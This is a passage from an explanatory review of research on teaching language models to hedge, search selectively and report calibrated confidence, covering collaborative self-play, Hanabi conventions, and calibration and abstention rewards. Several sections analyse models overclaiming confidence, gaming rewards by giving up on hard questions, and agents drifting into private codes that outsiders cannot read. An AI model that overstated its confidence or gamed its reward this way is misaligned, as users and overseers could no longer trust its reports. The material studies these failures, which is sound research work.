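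The second row shows a gap in the argument. When both helpers are guessing, the team earns 0.25 whether both hedge, both claim to know or one does each. The reward therefore doesn't train the model to hedge on questions that nobody in the team can answer, although these are the questions on which a user most needs a warning. The labels also make no difference when both helpers would be right 95% of the time from memory, since two hedges earn as much as two confident answers. Any learning about such questions has to carry over from cases where one helper knew more than the other, or come from the prompt's instruction to mark guesses.

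Mutual overclaiming can even be stable. If both helpers are guessing and claiming to know, a helper that switches to searching has its answer chosen only half the time. Switching is worthwhile only if (α₁ + β)/2 − δ > β, so α₁ must exceed β by more than 2δ, compared with δ in the original game. With β = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, a tool that is right 40% of the time is accurate enough to support (S, G), but not to make either of two overclaiming helpers switch to searching. With a penalty of 0.01, the range of accuracies where this happens is only one percentage point wide.

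In the third row the friend is confident and nearly always wrong, and the team does better if the helper overclaims. In general, marking a guess as ANSWER changes the team's success by half the difference between the guess's accuracy and that of the friend's confident reply. The reward therefore favours claiming confidence whenever the guess is more accurate than the friend's reply, however inaccurate it is. This encourages giving the better reply the stronger label, but it sets no minimum accuracy for ANSWER. A team's labels could be optimal for the game even if its answers were right 40% of the time and its hedges 10% of the time. If such a model then worked alone, a user would be wrong to rely on its answers.

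### Hedging after a failed search

The game also leaves out the option for a helper to search, find nothing useful and hedge. An agent should do this when, for example, its five passages about *The Girl* don't identify the author of a book with that title. Adding this option changes the advice about tools.

Suppose two helpers each have a tool that finds the answer 60% of the time, independently. A helper is right when its tool finds the answer; otherwise it guesses and is right 25% of the time. Either helper alone is therefore right 70% of the time. If both search and always reply with ANSWER, as in the original game, the team is still right 70% of the time, so the second search is wasted. If each helper hedges when its search fails, the asker receives at least one well-founded ANSWER 84% of the time, and the team's success rate rises to 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.88.

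The second search now adds 0.18, which is more than the 0.1 penalty for searching, so both helpers search. The original game has no equilibrium in which both do. In this version, two equally good tools are worth having as long as they fail on different questions. The theorem requires one tool to be clearly better partly because it assumes that every search ends in a confident answer. In the actual training, helpers may hedge after searching, so the theorem probably understates the value of honest labels.

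### Who pays for a search

In the game, each helper is penalized only for its own searches, while in training a penalty for every search is subtracted from a score that all the copies share. Both versions have the same equilibria because the other helper's penalty depends only on that helper's own choice. Subtracting it lowers a helper's reward by the same amount whether or not the helper searches, so it doesn't change which option is better.

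The helpers rank the equilibria differently under private costs than under the team reward. With tools at 80% and 75% and private costs, the first helper earns 0.70 if it searches and 0.75 if the other searches with the worse tool. The second also prefers the other to search. Search is then a public good, as Eisenstein and colleagues note, because everyone benefits from it but each would like somebody else to provide it. Under the team reward, both helpers receive 0.70 when the better tool searches and 0.65 when the worse one does, so their preferences agree. The best outcome for the team is always an equilibrium, because any change that helped one helper would help both.

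The training algorithm can also move between equilibria, which the helpers in the game cannot do. Because it selects whole action sequences, it can change what both copies do at once. Choosing between tools of similar accuracy is still difficult. If ten independent rollouts use the 80% tool and ten use the 75% tool, the worse tool will come out ahead about 40% of the time, counting ties as half. Over thousands of questions, the better tool should still supply more of the training examples.

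### Why the labels keep their meaning

The asker also learns during training, so treating its rule as fixed overlooks a further problem. A team that swapped the meanings of ANSWER and HEDGE would receive the same payoffs, so this reversed code is an equilibrium whenever the ordinary one is. The asker could also ignore the labels. The helpers would then have no reason to choose them carefully, and the asker would have no reason to start paying attention to them.

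Which of these possibilities occurs depends on the model's behavior before training, which comes from the prompts and its knowledge of English. Eisenstein and colleagues report that the untrained asker relays the ANSWER reply in 80% of rollouts with one ANSWER and one HEDGE.

Suppose the asker passes on the hedged reply in the other 20% of cases, and that one helper has an answer that is right 80% of the time while the other has a guess that is right 25% of the time. If the first helper replies with ANSWER and the second hedges, the team's probability of success is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.69. It falls to 0.525 if both reply with ANSWER, and to 0.36 if they reverse the labels. Honest labels therefore produce the most successful rollouts from the first round, and training on those rollouts should strengthen the asker's habit of trusting ANSWER. If the untrained asker had favoured ANSWER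 only 50% of the time, the labels would have made no difference at first. Below 50%, training would have led towards the reversed labels.

Because the replies are anonymous, the asker can't ignore the labels and learn which helper to trust instead. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this design choice in a separate experiment.

### Private conventions in Hanabi

Reversed codes do appear when agents learn from scratch. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. Players must play the cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, and the highest possible score is 25. A player can spend a token to give a hint, pointing out all the cards of one colour or one number in the partner's hand. If two players agree to name a colour only when the card is ready to play, the hint "green" also means "play it".

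Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 Hanabi agents separately by self-play. The agents averaged 23.97 points when each played with a copy of itself, but only 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs, which had learned different codes. In one pair, an agent named the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, and the partner took this as an instruction to play the second card.

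The researchers' remedy, called other-play, randomly relabels the colours for each agent during training so that no agent can rely on a code that depends on a particular colour. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. This self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents trained the same way from different random starting points, so agents from separate runs can score well with one another and still score poorly with people.

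Relabelling would not help with ANSWER and HEDGE. Hanabi's colours can be shuffled because a hint about a green card gives true information about that card, whatever the colours are called. If training randomly swapped ANSWER and HEDGE between the copies, the labels would carry no information and the asker would learn to ignore them.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem by changing how an agent interprets its partner's moves. The agent chooses each action as if all earlier moves had come from a fixed starting policy (a rule for choosing actions) and all later moves will come from the policy it is learning. If the starting policy acts at random, the agent learns from a hint that a card is green only that the card is green. It reads nothing into its partner's decision to give that hint, so private codes never form.

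In a toy game that shows the difference, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light bulb without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small guaranteed reward. In ten separate runs of self-play, the agents learned to signal with the bulb, but "on" meant dog in some runs and cat in others. Pairs from different runs scored +10 or −10, depending on whether their codes matched. Agents trained with off-belief learning removed the barrier and earned 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

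ANSWER and HEDGE are like the light bulb, because sending them carries no penalty and the rules of the game give them no meaning. Helpers in collaborative self-play send only a label and a short answer. If a helper also sent the passage it had found, the asker could check it for itself, which would be equivalent to removing the barrier.

In Hanabi, off-belief agents scored 20.92 with their own copies and 20.85 with independently trained partners, so they had learned to play in nearly the same way. Hu and colleagues then repeated the training, using each finished agent as the starting policy for the next level. Fourth-level agents scored 24.10 with their own copies and 23.76 with independently trained partners. With a partner trained to imitate human players, the first-level agent scored 13.56 and the fourth-level agent scored 16.76, while an other-play agent built on the same network scored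 8.55.

Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) confirmed in *The Convention Gap* that the higher levels do use conventions. They calculated how often each played card should fail if a player knew only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted how often the cards actually failed. A positive gap means that the partner's choices carried more information than the hints literally contained. The gap was 1.6 percentage points for first-level agents and 21.7 for fifth-level agents. For pairs of humans it was 26.2 points, because the cards they played should have failed 31.4% of the time but failed only 5.3% of the time. Conventions are therefore a normal part of good cooperation, and they do harm only when a partner doesn't share them.

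This suggests a variant of collaborative self-play that Eisenstein and colleagues did not use, in which the starting policy is the untrained model, which already uses the labels roughly in their English sense. With a random starting policy, an off-belief asker would ignore HEDGE, because a label chosen at random reveals nothing. With the untrained model, each copy would have to interpret its friends' labels as that model would have meant them, so the labels' meanings could not reverse during training. However, the asker would underrate its friends as their hedging improved, unless the researchers periodically updated the starting policy.

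### Could a language model drift into a private code?

Unlike the Hanabi agents, which began without any language, a language model begins with words that have established meanings, and it doesn't readily invent new ones. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) tested models on reference games in which players repeatedly describe the same items to each other. People develop a shorthand in such games, but none of the models did without special training, and their messages often grew longer.

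Training on results alone can change this. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved that reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer puts no limit on how far the reasoning text a model writes before its answer can drift from human language, whereas fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples does. Collaborative self-play uses fine-tuning, but the model generates new examples in every round and the final result determines which ones are kept, so the limit proved for fine-tuning does not directly apply.

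Sullivan and Koller trained three small models on school mathematics, with five runs for each model and method. They then asked the models to guess an answer from part of another run's reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained by reinforcement learning were worse at following one another's reasoning than runs trained by fine-tuning. The opposite was true for Qwen. Their explanation is that Qwen could already do much of the task and had little new to learn, while the other two had to find new ways of working and changed their language in the process. If that is right, ANSWER and HEDGE are fairly safe from such changes, because the untrained model already uses them in a way that helps the team. The evidence is limited to models of at most 1.5 billion parameters and one set of problems.

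The team's reward can't reveal a reversed code, because a team using one would score just as high. A researcher has to pair the trained helpers with someone from outside the team, such as the untrained asker, or count how often hedged and unhedged answers are right. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (2026) proposes a more formal check for agents in general, which tests them on shared events and lets them rely only on terms they apply in nearly the same way. This reduced disagreement by 72–96% in simulations and by 51% between fine-tuned language models. Such a test measures only whether agents agree with each other, so it can detect a reversed code only if at least one participant uses HEDGE as people do. Eisenstein and colleagues tested their trained model outside the team and found that its hedged answers were more likely to be wrong, so it had not reversed the code.

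## What did the trained agents learn?

Eisenstein and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model that Google released in 2024, and then tested a single copy with the ASK action disabled. In each test, the copy had either the Wikipedia or the PubMed tool.

The training questions came from two collections, each suited to one of the two tools. BioASQ contains biomedical questions written by experts, and PopQA contains questions about single facts on people, places and works, many of them little known. The tests added two collections that were not used in training. Natural Questions contains queries that people typed into Google, and EntityQuestions, like PopQA, contains questions about single facts. Both suit Wikipedia, and the agent still had the tools it had trained with, so the tests can't show whether its judgement would carry over to a new tool.

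### Four ways to prepare the agent

| Condition | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Prompting alone | Instructions and worked examples, with no further training |
| Collaborative self-play | Training on the team's successful rollouts, with anonymous helpers |
| Collaborative self-play with identities revealed | The same training, except that the asker sees which helper sent each reply |
| Action supervision | Training on examples that directly label the action the model should have taken |

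Collaborative self-play and action supervision both need an answer key, but only action supervision uses it to label individual actions.

None of the four conditions trains a lone agent on the team's score, F1 minus a penalty for each search. That score would also give a lone agent an incentive to learn when a search is worth the penalty, so without this comparison it is hard to say how much of any improvement in searching depends on having teammates. Learning to hedge from this kind of reward does require a listener, because a lone agent's choice between ANSWER and HEDGE would not affect its score.

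### Searching less, for better and worse

The largest change was in the PubMed agent's results on PopQA. This agent searches biomedical abstracts, while PopQA's questions are about such things as film directors and birthplaces. With prompting alone, the agent searched on 97.7% of the questions and scored an F1 of 0.112. After collaborative self-play, it searched on 19.1% and scored 0.235.

The trained agent did better with far fewer searches, which suggests that many of the searches it made before training did harm. A model with five irrelevant passages in its prompt may copy a name from them when it would otherwise have produced the right one from memory. The effort penalty can explain little of the benefit. At 0.01 per search, making fewer searches reduced the penalty by about 0.008 per question, while the F1 score rose by 0.123. A team would therefore have had good reason to drop these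 searches even without the penalty.

This result is less clear evidence of self-knowledge. The agent's prompt describes what the collection contains, so it can avoid most of the useless searches by noticing that a question is not about medicine, without knowing whether it remembers the answer. The prompted model had the same description and searched anyway, so training did teach the agent something useful, but a fixed rule against using PubMed for general knowledge would have prevented many of the same searches.

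Part of the rise in F1 may also come from shorter answers. Extra words lower the F1 of a correct answer, so "It was Forges de Pompey" would score only 0.75, and training on the best-scoring rollouts favours the bare name. An F1 of 0.235 is still low. An agent at this level answers most of the questions wrong, so a user depends heavily on its hedges.

Searching less can lower an agent's accuracy, as it did for the Wikipedia agent on EntityQuestions. The agent scored 0.521 with prompting alone, 0.434 after collaborative self-play (about 17% lower) and 0.373 after action supervision (about 28% lower). This is a poor result for both kinds of training, especially because the questions resemble those in PopQA.

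At a penalty of 0.01 per search, searching less cannot make up for this loss. If the agent searches at most once per question, cutting the search rate from 100% to zero saves one penalty per question. The trained agent lost 0.087 in F1, so it could come out ahead only if the penalty were above 0.087. At 0.01, the untrained agent does better on the score that training was supposed to raise. This evidence suggests that a developer who has little need to limit searches and has a tool that suits the questions would do better to let the prompted model search.

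### Putting the questions in order

Average scores depend on both how often an agent searches and whether it searches on the right questions. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also plotted curves that separate the two. The curves rank the questions by the probabilities that the model gives to its possible actions, with one set for searching and another for the choice between answering and hedging.

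An invented example with four questions shows how ranking affects the value of a search.

| Question | Answer from memory | Answer after a search |
|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong | Right |
| B | Right | Right |
| C | Wrong | Wrong |
| D | Right | Wrong |

Without searching, the agent gets two questions right, B and D. If it searches on all four, it also gets two right, A and B. With one to three searches, its score depends on which questions it searches on. An agent that searches on A first gets three right after one search, and keeps all three until it also searches on D. An agent that starts with D drops to one right answer and gets back to two only when it searches on A. Both agents have the same memory and the same tool, but the first has better judgement about when to use the tool.

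This is a stricter test than the PubMed agent's average on PopQA, because when all the questions come from one collection, noticing that they are not about medicine does little to help the agent rank them. The agent has to tell which facts it remembers, or which searches will succeed.

The second set of curves tests selective prediction, with the model's preference for ANSWER over HEDGE as its confidence.

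Collaborative self-play improved on prompting in both respects. Action supervision was somewhat better at ranking answers, as expected, since it trains on that distinction. But its decisions about when to search carried over less well to the unfamiliar collections, possibly because a direct label reflects one model's record on one set of questions, while the team's score compares searching with not searching in every rollout. The experiments don't establish this explanation, and two new collections are a small sample for concluding that one method generalizes better.

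The ranking also affects how to interpret the loss on EntityQuestions. An agent may prioritize the right questions for searching and still search too rarely. A developer could correct this after training by lowering the probability threshold at which the agent searches, but that would not help an agent that searches on the wrong questions.

For these curves, Eisenstein and colleagues took the answers from the base model and only the decisions from the trained ones. Every method therefore has the same right and wrong answers, so a better curve cannot result from tidier wording or from facts the model learned during training. This is a sensible control, and it removes one of the doubts about the F1 scores. But the curves describe a combination that nobody would deploy, because users of a trained agent receive that agent's own answers. If the agent has learned an author's name that the base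 model got wrong, a hedge on that question counts as a success on the curve but is an unnecessary warning in practice.

The curves measure ranking quality, though the paper calls these results calibration. They show that answers the model is more inclined to hedge are more often wrong. They don't show how often an unhedged answer is right, which someone reading a single answer needs to know. Unhedged answers could be right 90% of the time or 50% of the time and still produce a good curve. The team's reward sets no minimum accuracy for ANSWER, so it gives no reason to expect the higher figure.

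### What happens when the asker knows its friends

The third condition comes closest to testing why the method works, because the asker can see which helper sent each reply and no longer has to rely on the labels.

The table extends the earlier overclaiming example to an asker that knows its helpers. It gives the team's chance of success when the Wikipedia helper answers correctly 80% of the time and the PubMed helper guesses correctly 25% of the time.

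| | The second helper marks its guess HEDGE | The second helper marks its guess ANSWER |
|---|---|---|
| Asker sees only the labels | 0.80 | 0.525 |
| Asker knows which helper suits the question | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the asker knows whom to trust, it ignores the PubMed helper on a history question, however the helper labels its answer. Overclaiming then carries no penalty, so training does not discourage it. The team should perform just as well, but its members should become worse at marking their guesses.

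Eisenstein and colleagues found that when identities were revealed, task scores held up but the ranking of answers got worse. Both versions trained the same model on the same questions with the same reward, so practice with the format or exposure to the facts can't easily explain the difference. The result supports their claim that honest hedging develops because another agent needs the information.

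It also shows how easily the effect can disappear. A developer building a team of agents would normally tell each one who is speaking, because the information is useful and hiding it takes deliberate effort. The agents would then lose some of their ability to mark guesses, but the team's score would not reveal this. The loss would become visible only when an agent worked alone for a user who had no other way to judge its answers.

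The comparison changes only one source of information in one kind of team, with two helpers whose strengths are easy to tell apart by topic. If several helpers had similar tools, knowing their names would be less useful to the asker, and it might keep relying on the labels. The experiment also doesn't show that anonymity is enough to make the asker rely on the labels. An asker that could check a helper's passages itself would need the labels less, even if it didn't know who had sent the passages.

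### A gain the theory does not predict

The two-helper game should fairly directly improve searching, but its effect on hedging about remembered facts is less certain. Eisenstein and colleagues caution that better hedging may not emerge, because the helpers are copies with the same parametric knowledge. The trained model nevertheless became better at identifying which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

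Training the model on its own output may have strengthened a distinction it already made. The identity experiment suggests that this isn't the full explanation, because the model in that experiment was also trained on its own output but ranked its answers less well.

Another possibility is that the helpers learn how reliable their memory is by competing with each other's searches. Suppose one helper has searched and gives a confident answer that is right 80% of the time, while the other has not searched. If the second helper remembers the fact well and would be right 95% of the time, marking its reply ANSWER raises the team's success from 0.80 to 0.875, because the asker sometimes picks the better reply. If it would be right only 25% of the time, the same label lowers the team's success, as in the table above. The second helper therefore has a reason to use ANSWER for facts it remembers well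 and HEDGE for facts it doesn't. Both helpers have the same memory, so this reason exists only because the first helper's reply came from a search.

On this account, the effect should be weaker when the asker knows which helper is which, because an asker that always follows the Wikipedia helper will ignore the other's confidence. The effect was indeed weaker in that case. The account also implies that a team without search tools would learn little about hedging, which would be simple to test. Until someone does, the improvement lacks a confirmed explanation, and it may not appear in teams with other tools or on other kinds of question.

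### Later work

Eisenstein and colleagues released the paper in March 2025 and revised it in August for that year's Conference on Language Modeling. The revised version still tests only one model, Gemma 2 9B, on short factual questions with known answers. The method needs those answers to score a team. Agents that write reports or software rarely have an answer key to check their work against. A long answer may also contain twenty claims that deserve different degrees of confidence, which a single label for the whole reply would not show.

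The closest successor comes from nearly the same team. Six of its seven authors worked on the original. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, applied the training method to ambiguous questions. An example is "How many basketball national championships does Louisville have?", which could refer to the men's team or the women's. An assistant can guess which one the user means, give both answers, or ask. One copy of the model plays the user, who knows the intended meaning, and another plays the assistant. The score for a conversation is

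reward = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the assistant's final answer)

Accuracy is again measured by F1, now on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant's prompt includes α and β, so a single model can learn to behave differently for users who dislike questions and users who dislike long replies. Suppose the assistant knows both answers, the two meanings are equally likely, a direct answer takes one word, and a reply that covers both meanings takes seven. The best choice then depends on α and β.

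| Prices | Guess | Ask first | Give both answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 10, β = 10 | 40 | **80** | 30 |
| α = 60, β = 2 | 48 | 38 | **86** |
| α = 60, β = 10 | **40** | 30 | 30 |

Luck is a problem here too, because an assistant that guesses what the user meant will sometimes be right. Berant and colleagues again compare the average rewards of action sequences, but they also average over all the meanings of a question. A lucky guess that the user meant the men's team is then averaged with the failures of the same guess when the user meant the women's team.

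The trained assistant adapted to the stated penalties, including values it had not seen in training, and improved both its reward and its accuracy. Prompted models did not adapt, even when they wrote out their reasoning about which action would score best. The main experiments again used Gemma 2 9B, but Berant and colleagues also report results with the smaller Gemma 2 2B and with Qwen 3 4B, from another developer, Alibaba. Unlike the earlier paper, theirs includes a comparison with a model fine-tuned only on high-scoring direct answers, which shows how much of the improvement comes from learning the expected format.

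This is evidence that selecting rollouts by their sequence of actions can teach a model when a step is worth the extra effort, in a second task and with a different partner. It does not replicate the results on hedging, because the assistant has no HEDGE action. The copy that plays the user is also not trained, so the two do not develop their signals together. The simulated user sometimes ignored the assistant and answered from its own memory, a problem that could arise with any asker. The researchers had to discard rollouts in which the user's final answer shared too few words with the assistant's reply. In one of their two collections, they avoided much of this problem by giving the assistant a financial document that the user could not see.

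Both papers keep the agents' exchanges short and tightly controlled. *MT-PingEval* (2026), a benchmark of cooperative games in which each player holds private information, gives some idea of how existing models manage with more freedom. It fixes the total number of tokens the players may use and varies the number of turns. The models generally did no better with more turns, and often did worse, even though extra turns let a player ask about what it is missing and respond to what it hears. They used some of their tokens on needless apologies and agreed with each other uncritically. In an image-guessing game, people were more accurate than the models and used far fewer tokens. If an asker agrees with whatever it hears, its helpers have little reason to say when they are guessing, so a version of collaborative self-play with open conversation would have to train the asker as well as the helpers.

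## Can a model be rewarded directly for admitting doubt?

In collaborative self-play, a helper's hedge raises the score only if another agent uses it. A simpler approach is to reward a single model directly for how it reports its own doubt. Most language models have been trained with rewards that discourage admitting doubt.

### Why guessing pays

If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing never does worse than admitting doubt. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models under such scoring to students who guess on a hard exam.

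The same incentive affects testing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that the vast majority of popular benchmarks grade answers only as right or wrong, and that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

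Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors on four more capable models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Over 4,326 SimpleQA questions, this reduced every model's errors but also reduced accuracy, because some of the discarded answers were right. A developer who ranks models by accuracy would therefore reject this method.

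Errors can arise before any scoring, when a model is trained to predict text. In a simplified mathematical setting, the same researchers show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but rewarding only correct answers provides no incentive to do so.

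Before researchers changed the reward, they used training examples to teach models to admit doubt. One early method, R-Tuning, fine-tuned a model to express certainty on questions it had answered correctly and doubt on those it had answered incorrectly, much as action supervision does. These labels reflect the model's answers before fine-tuning, whereas a reward scores the answers it gives throughout training.

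### Scoring the stated confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) asks the model for an answer and a number q, its confidence that the answer is right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, score the pair with

reward = y − (y − q)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness and the second subtracts the answer's Brier score.

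If the answer is right with probability p, the Brier term averages p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to p − 2pq + q². Subtracting this from p gives

average reward = 2pq − q² = p² − (p − q)²

The second form shows that the model does best by reporting q = p, which earns p² on average. If it has a 30% chance of being right, it earns an average of 0.09 by reporting 0.3, 0 by reporting 0.6, and −0.27 by reporting 0.9. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

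With the Brier term alone, a model can most reliably score well by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting zero confidence in it. Adding a reward for correctness removes this incentive only if the Brier term is not weighted too heavily. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, tested several combinations on three small models. The table gives their accuracy figures for Qwen 2.5 3B on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages, some of which had been removed. The second column gives the average reward for an honest report at p = 0.3. A wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0 under every reward in the table.

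| Reward | Honest report at p = 0.3 | Accuracy, easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.30 | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier (as in RLCR) | 0.09 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier | −0.12 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | −0.31 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier only | −0.21 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When an honest answer has an expected reward below zero, the model can score better by giving up on the question. This happens below p = 0.5 with the doubled Brier term and below about 0.65 with the logarithmic score, so it affects hard questions most. By the end of training, the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Doubling the Brier term hardly affected accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to almost nothing on another. The single Brier term is safe in theory,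 and its accuracy in these tests was generally close to that of the correctness reward.

### What RLCR changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, the same Wikipedia collection. For each question, they removed one, both or neither of the passages needed to answer it, so the model had to notice when its evidence was incomplete. They then tested it on HotpotQA and on six collections it had not seen in training, which covered trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

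| | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six others | AUROC, six others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions and lost less than one point of accuracy. Ranking improved less, reaching an AUROC of 0.69. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, a model with a slightly higher AUROC of 0.71 had to discard half of its correct answers to cut errors from 25% to 5%.

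The model trained on correctness alone already contained some of the information that RLCR trains a model to express. Its stated confidence was useless for ranking, but the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers gave an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence. On the unfamiliar collections, these probabilities gave 0.60, worse than RLCR's 0.68.

RLCR also prompts the model to write an analysis of its uncertainty before it gives a number, so the improvement could come from the prompt instead of the reward. Damani and colleagues gave the same prompt to the model trained on correctness, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model without the analysis had an error of 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

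### Putting a price on errors

A second kind of reward leaves out the number and lets the model decline to answer. It gives 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for falling back, where c lies between 0 and 1. Falling back might mean saying "I don't know", undoing a change to a database or passing the task to somebody else.

An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p on average. Falling back always earns c. A model that maximizes its average reward should therefore attempt an answer only when p exceeds c.

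Choosing c sets the penalty for an error. Subtracting c from each of the three rewards and dividing by 1 − c leaves the rule unchanged, but a correct answer now earns 1, falling back earns 0 and an error loses c/(1 − c). With c = 0.75, an error loses three times as much as a correct answer earns. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the test question itself, so that a model can guess when there is no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. Under such instructions, GPT-5-mini became more accurate than o4-mini.

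TruthRL, which He, He and colleagues (2026) use as a baseline in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The model should therefore answer when it is more likely to be right than wrong. This incentive is the same for every question, although a wrong drug dose matters more than a wrong answer in a pub quiz, so the penalty suits some uses better than others.

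The three-way reward and RLCR are closely related. Suppose a user accepts an answer whenever its stated confidence q is at least c, and every value of c from 0 to 1 is equally likely. An accepted answer is worth y − c to this user, and a rejected one is worth nothing. Averaged over c, an answer is worth yq − q²/2. RLCR's reward simplifies to 2yq − q², which is twice that average. RLCR therefore prepares a model for users whose thresholds the developer doesn't know, while a fixed c prepares it for one particular threshold.

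### A correct rule that is hard to learn

A reward can favour the right behaviour and still fail to produce it. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* with a small neural network that moves through a maze. The agent succeeds if it reaches the goal within 50 steps and makes an error if it hits a wall or runs out of time. It can also fall back by walking down an open passage to a safe square. Every maze has a solution, so an agent that always chooses the safe square gives up rewards it could have learned to earn.

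The researchers first used standard policy-gradient methods, which sample several attempts and make the better ones more likely. The result depended heavily on c.

| Reward for the safe square | Result of training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | The agent almost stops falling back |
| 0.2 | It keeps some success but soon stops improving |
| 0.3 or more, at every value tested | It always falls back |

The rule "answer only when p exceeds c" explains how the agent gets into this state. Early in training it rarely solves a maze, so falling back earns more than trying. Falling back is the right choice for its current skill, but it leaves the agent fewer attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues found that the standard method could learn a useful policy when c was below the agent's current success rate.

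The agent then stays stuck because these methods learn from differences between sampled attempts, and an agent that always does the same thing produces no differences. Suppose it falls back 99.9% of the time and succeeds 0.1% of the time, with c = 0.4. In a simple model with one adjustable score for each outcome, the push towards success is the probability of success times its advantage over the average reward, or about 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006.

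The researchers' own method, GracefulRL, replaces the average reward with

(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so an agent that has nearly stopped succeeding still gets a strong signal. In the same example, the push towards success is about 0.6, a thousand times larger.

This objective does not reproduce the original rule exactly. Suppose each attempt at a question succeeds with a fixed probability p, and the model chooses how often to attempt it. If p is at least c, the model maximizes the objective by always attempting the question. If p is lower, the best rate of attempts is (1 − c)/(1 − p), which is above zero. With c = 0.8 and p = 0.2, the model should still try a quarter of the time. Those attempts are useful practice during training, but a user who had asked for caution would not want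 them. In the actual algorithm, when none of the sampled attempts at a question succeeds, training only discourages errors, so the model can learn to abstain on such questions entirely.

### Abstaining in mathematics and Minesweeper

Arora and colleagues next trained language models on mathematics problems. Each prompt ended with an instruction matching one of five values of c, from "always attempt an answer" at 0 to "avoid guessing" at 0.8, so a single model learned several degrees of caution.

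On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious instruction cut the four-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Since the model was wrong on 79.1% of questions before, its success rate was at most 20.9% then and 17.8% afterward, so at most about two thirds of the answers it still gave were correct. That is much better than the earlier one in five, but a model that followed the rule perfectly at c = 0.8 would be right on more than 80% of the questions it answered.

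The collapse seen in the maze also occurred here. A smaller model trained with a standard method at c = 0.4 learned to abstain on every training problem. With the logarithmic objective, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

Caution also improved success in Minesweeper, a puzzle in which one wrong move ends the game. A model trained with c = 0.5 completed 77.4% of boards and hit a mine on 6.0%, while a model with no reward for falling back completed 67.4% and hit a mine on 17.0%. The second model made most of its errors late in the game, when it was unlikely to finish the board and a safe move earned nothing. An agent working on a real task has the same incentive to take risks if its reward depends only on completing the task.

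### One model for every price

Ideally, a user could state how reliable the answers must be, and the model would adjust. An earlier attempt, Explicit Risk Thresholding, put a target accuracy in each prompt and varied the penalty for errors to match, but the model behaved the same way whatever the target. He et al. traced this to a routine step in GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards.

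Suppose half the answers in a group are right and half are wrong. An error earns −0.11 with a target of 0.1 and −9 with a target of 0.9. After the division, the right answers get +1 and the wrong ones −1 in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect. It still has some effect only in groups that contain correct answers, errors and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

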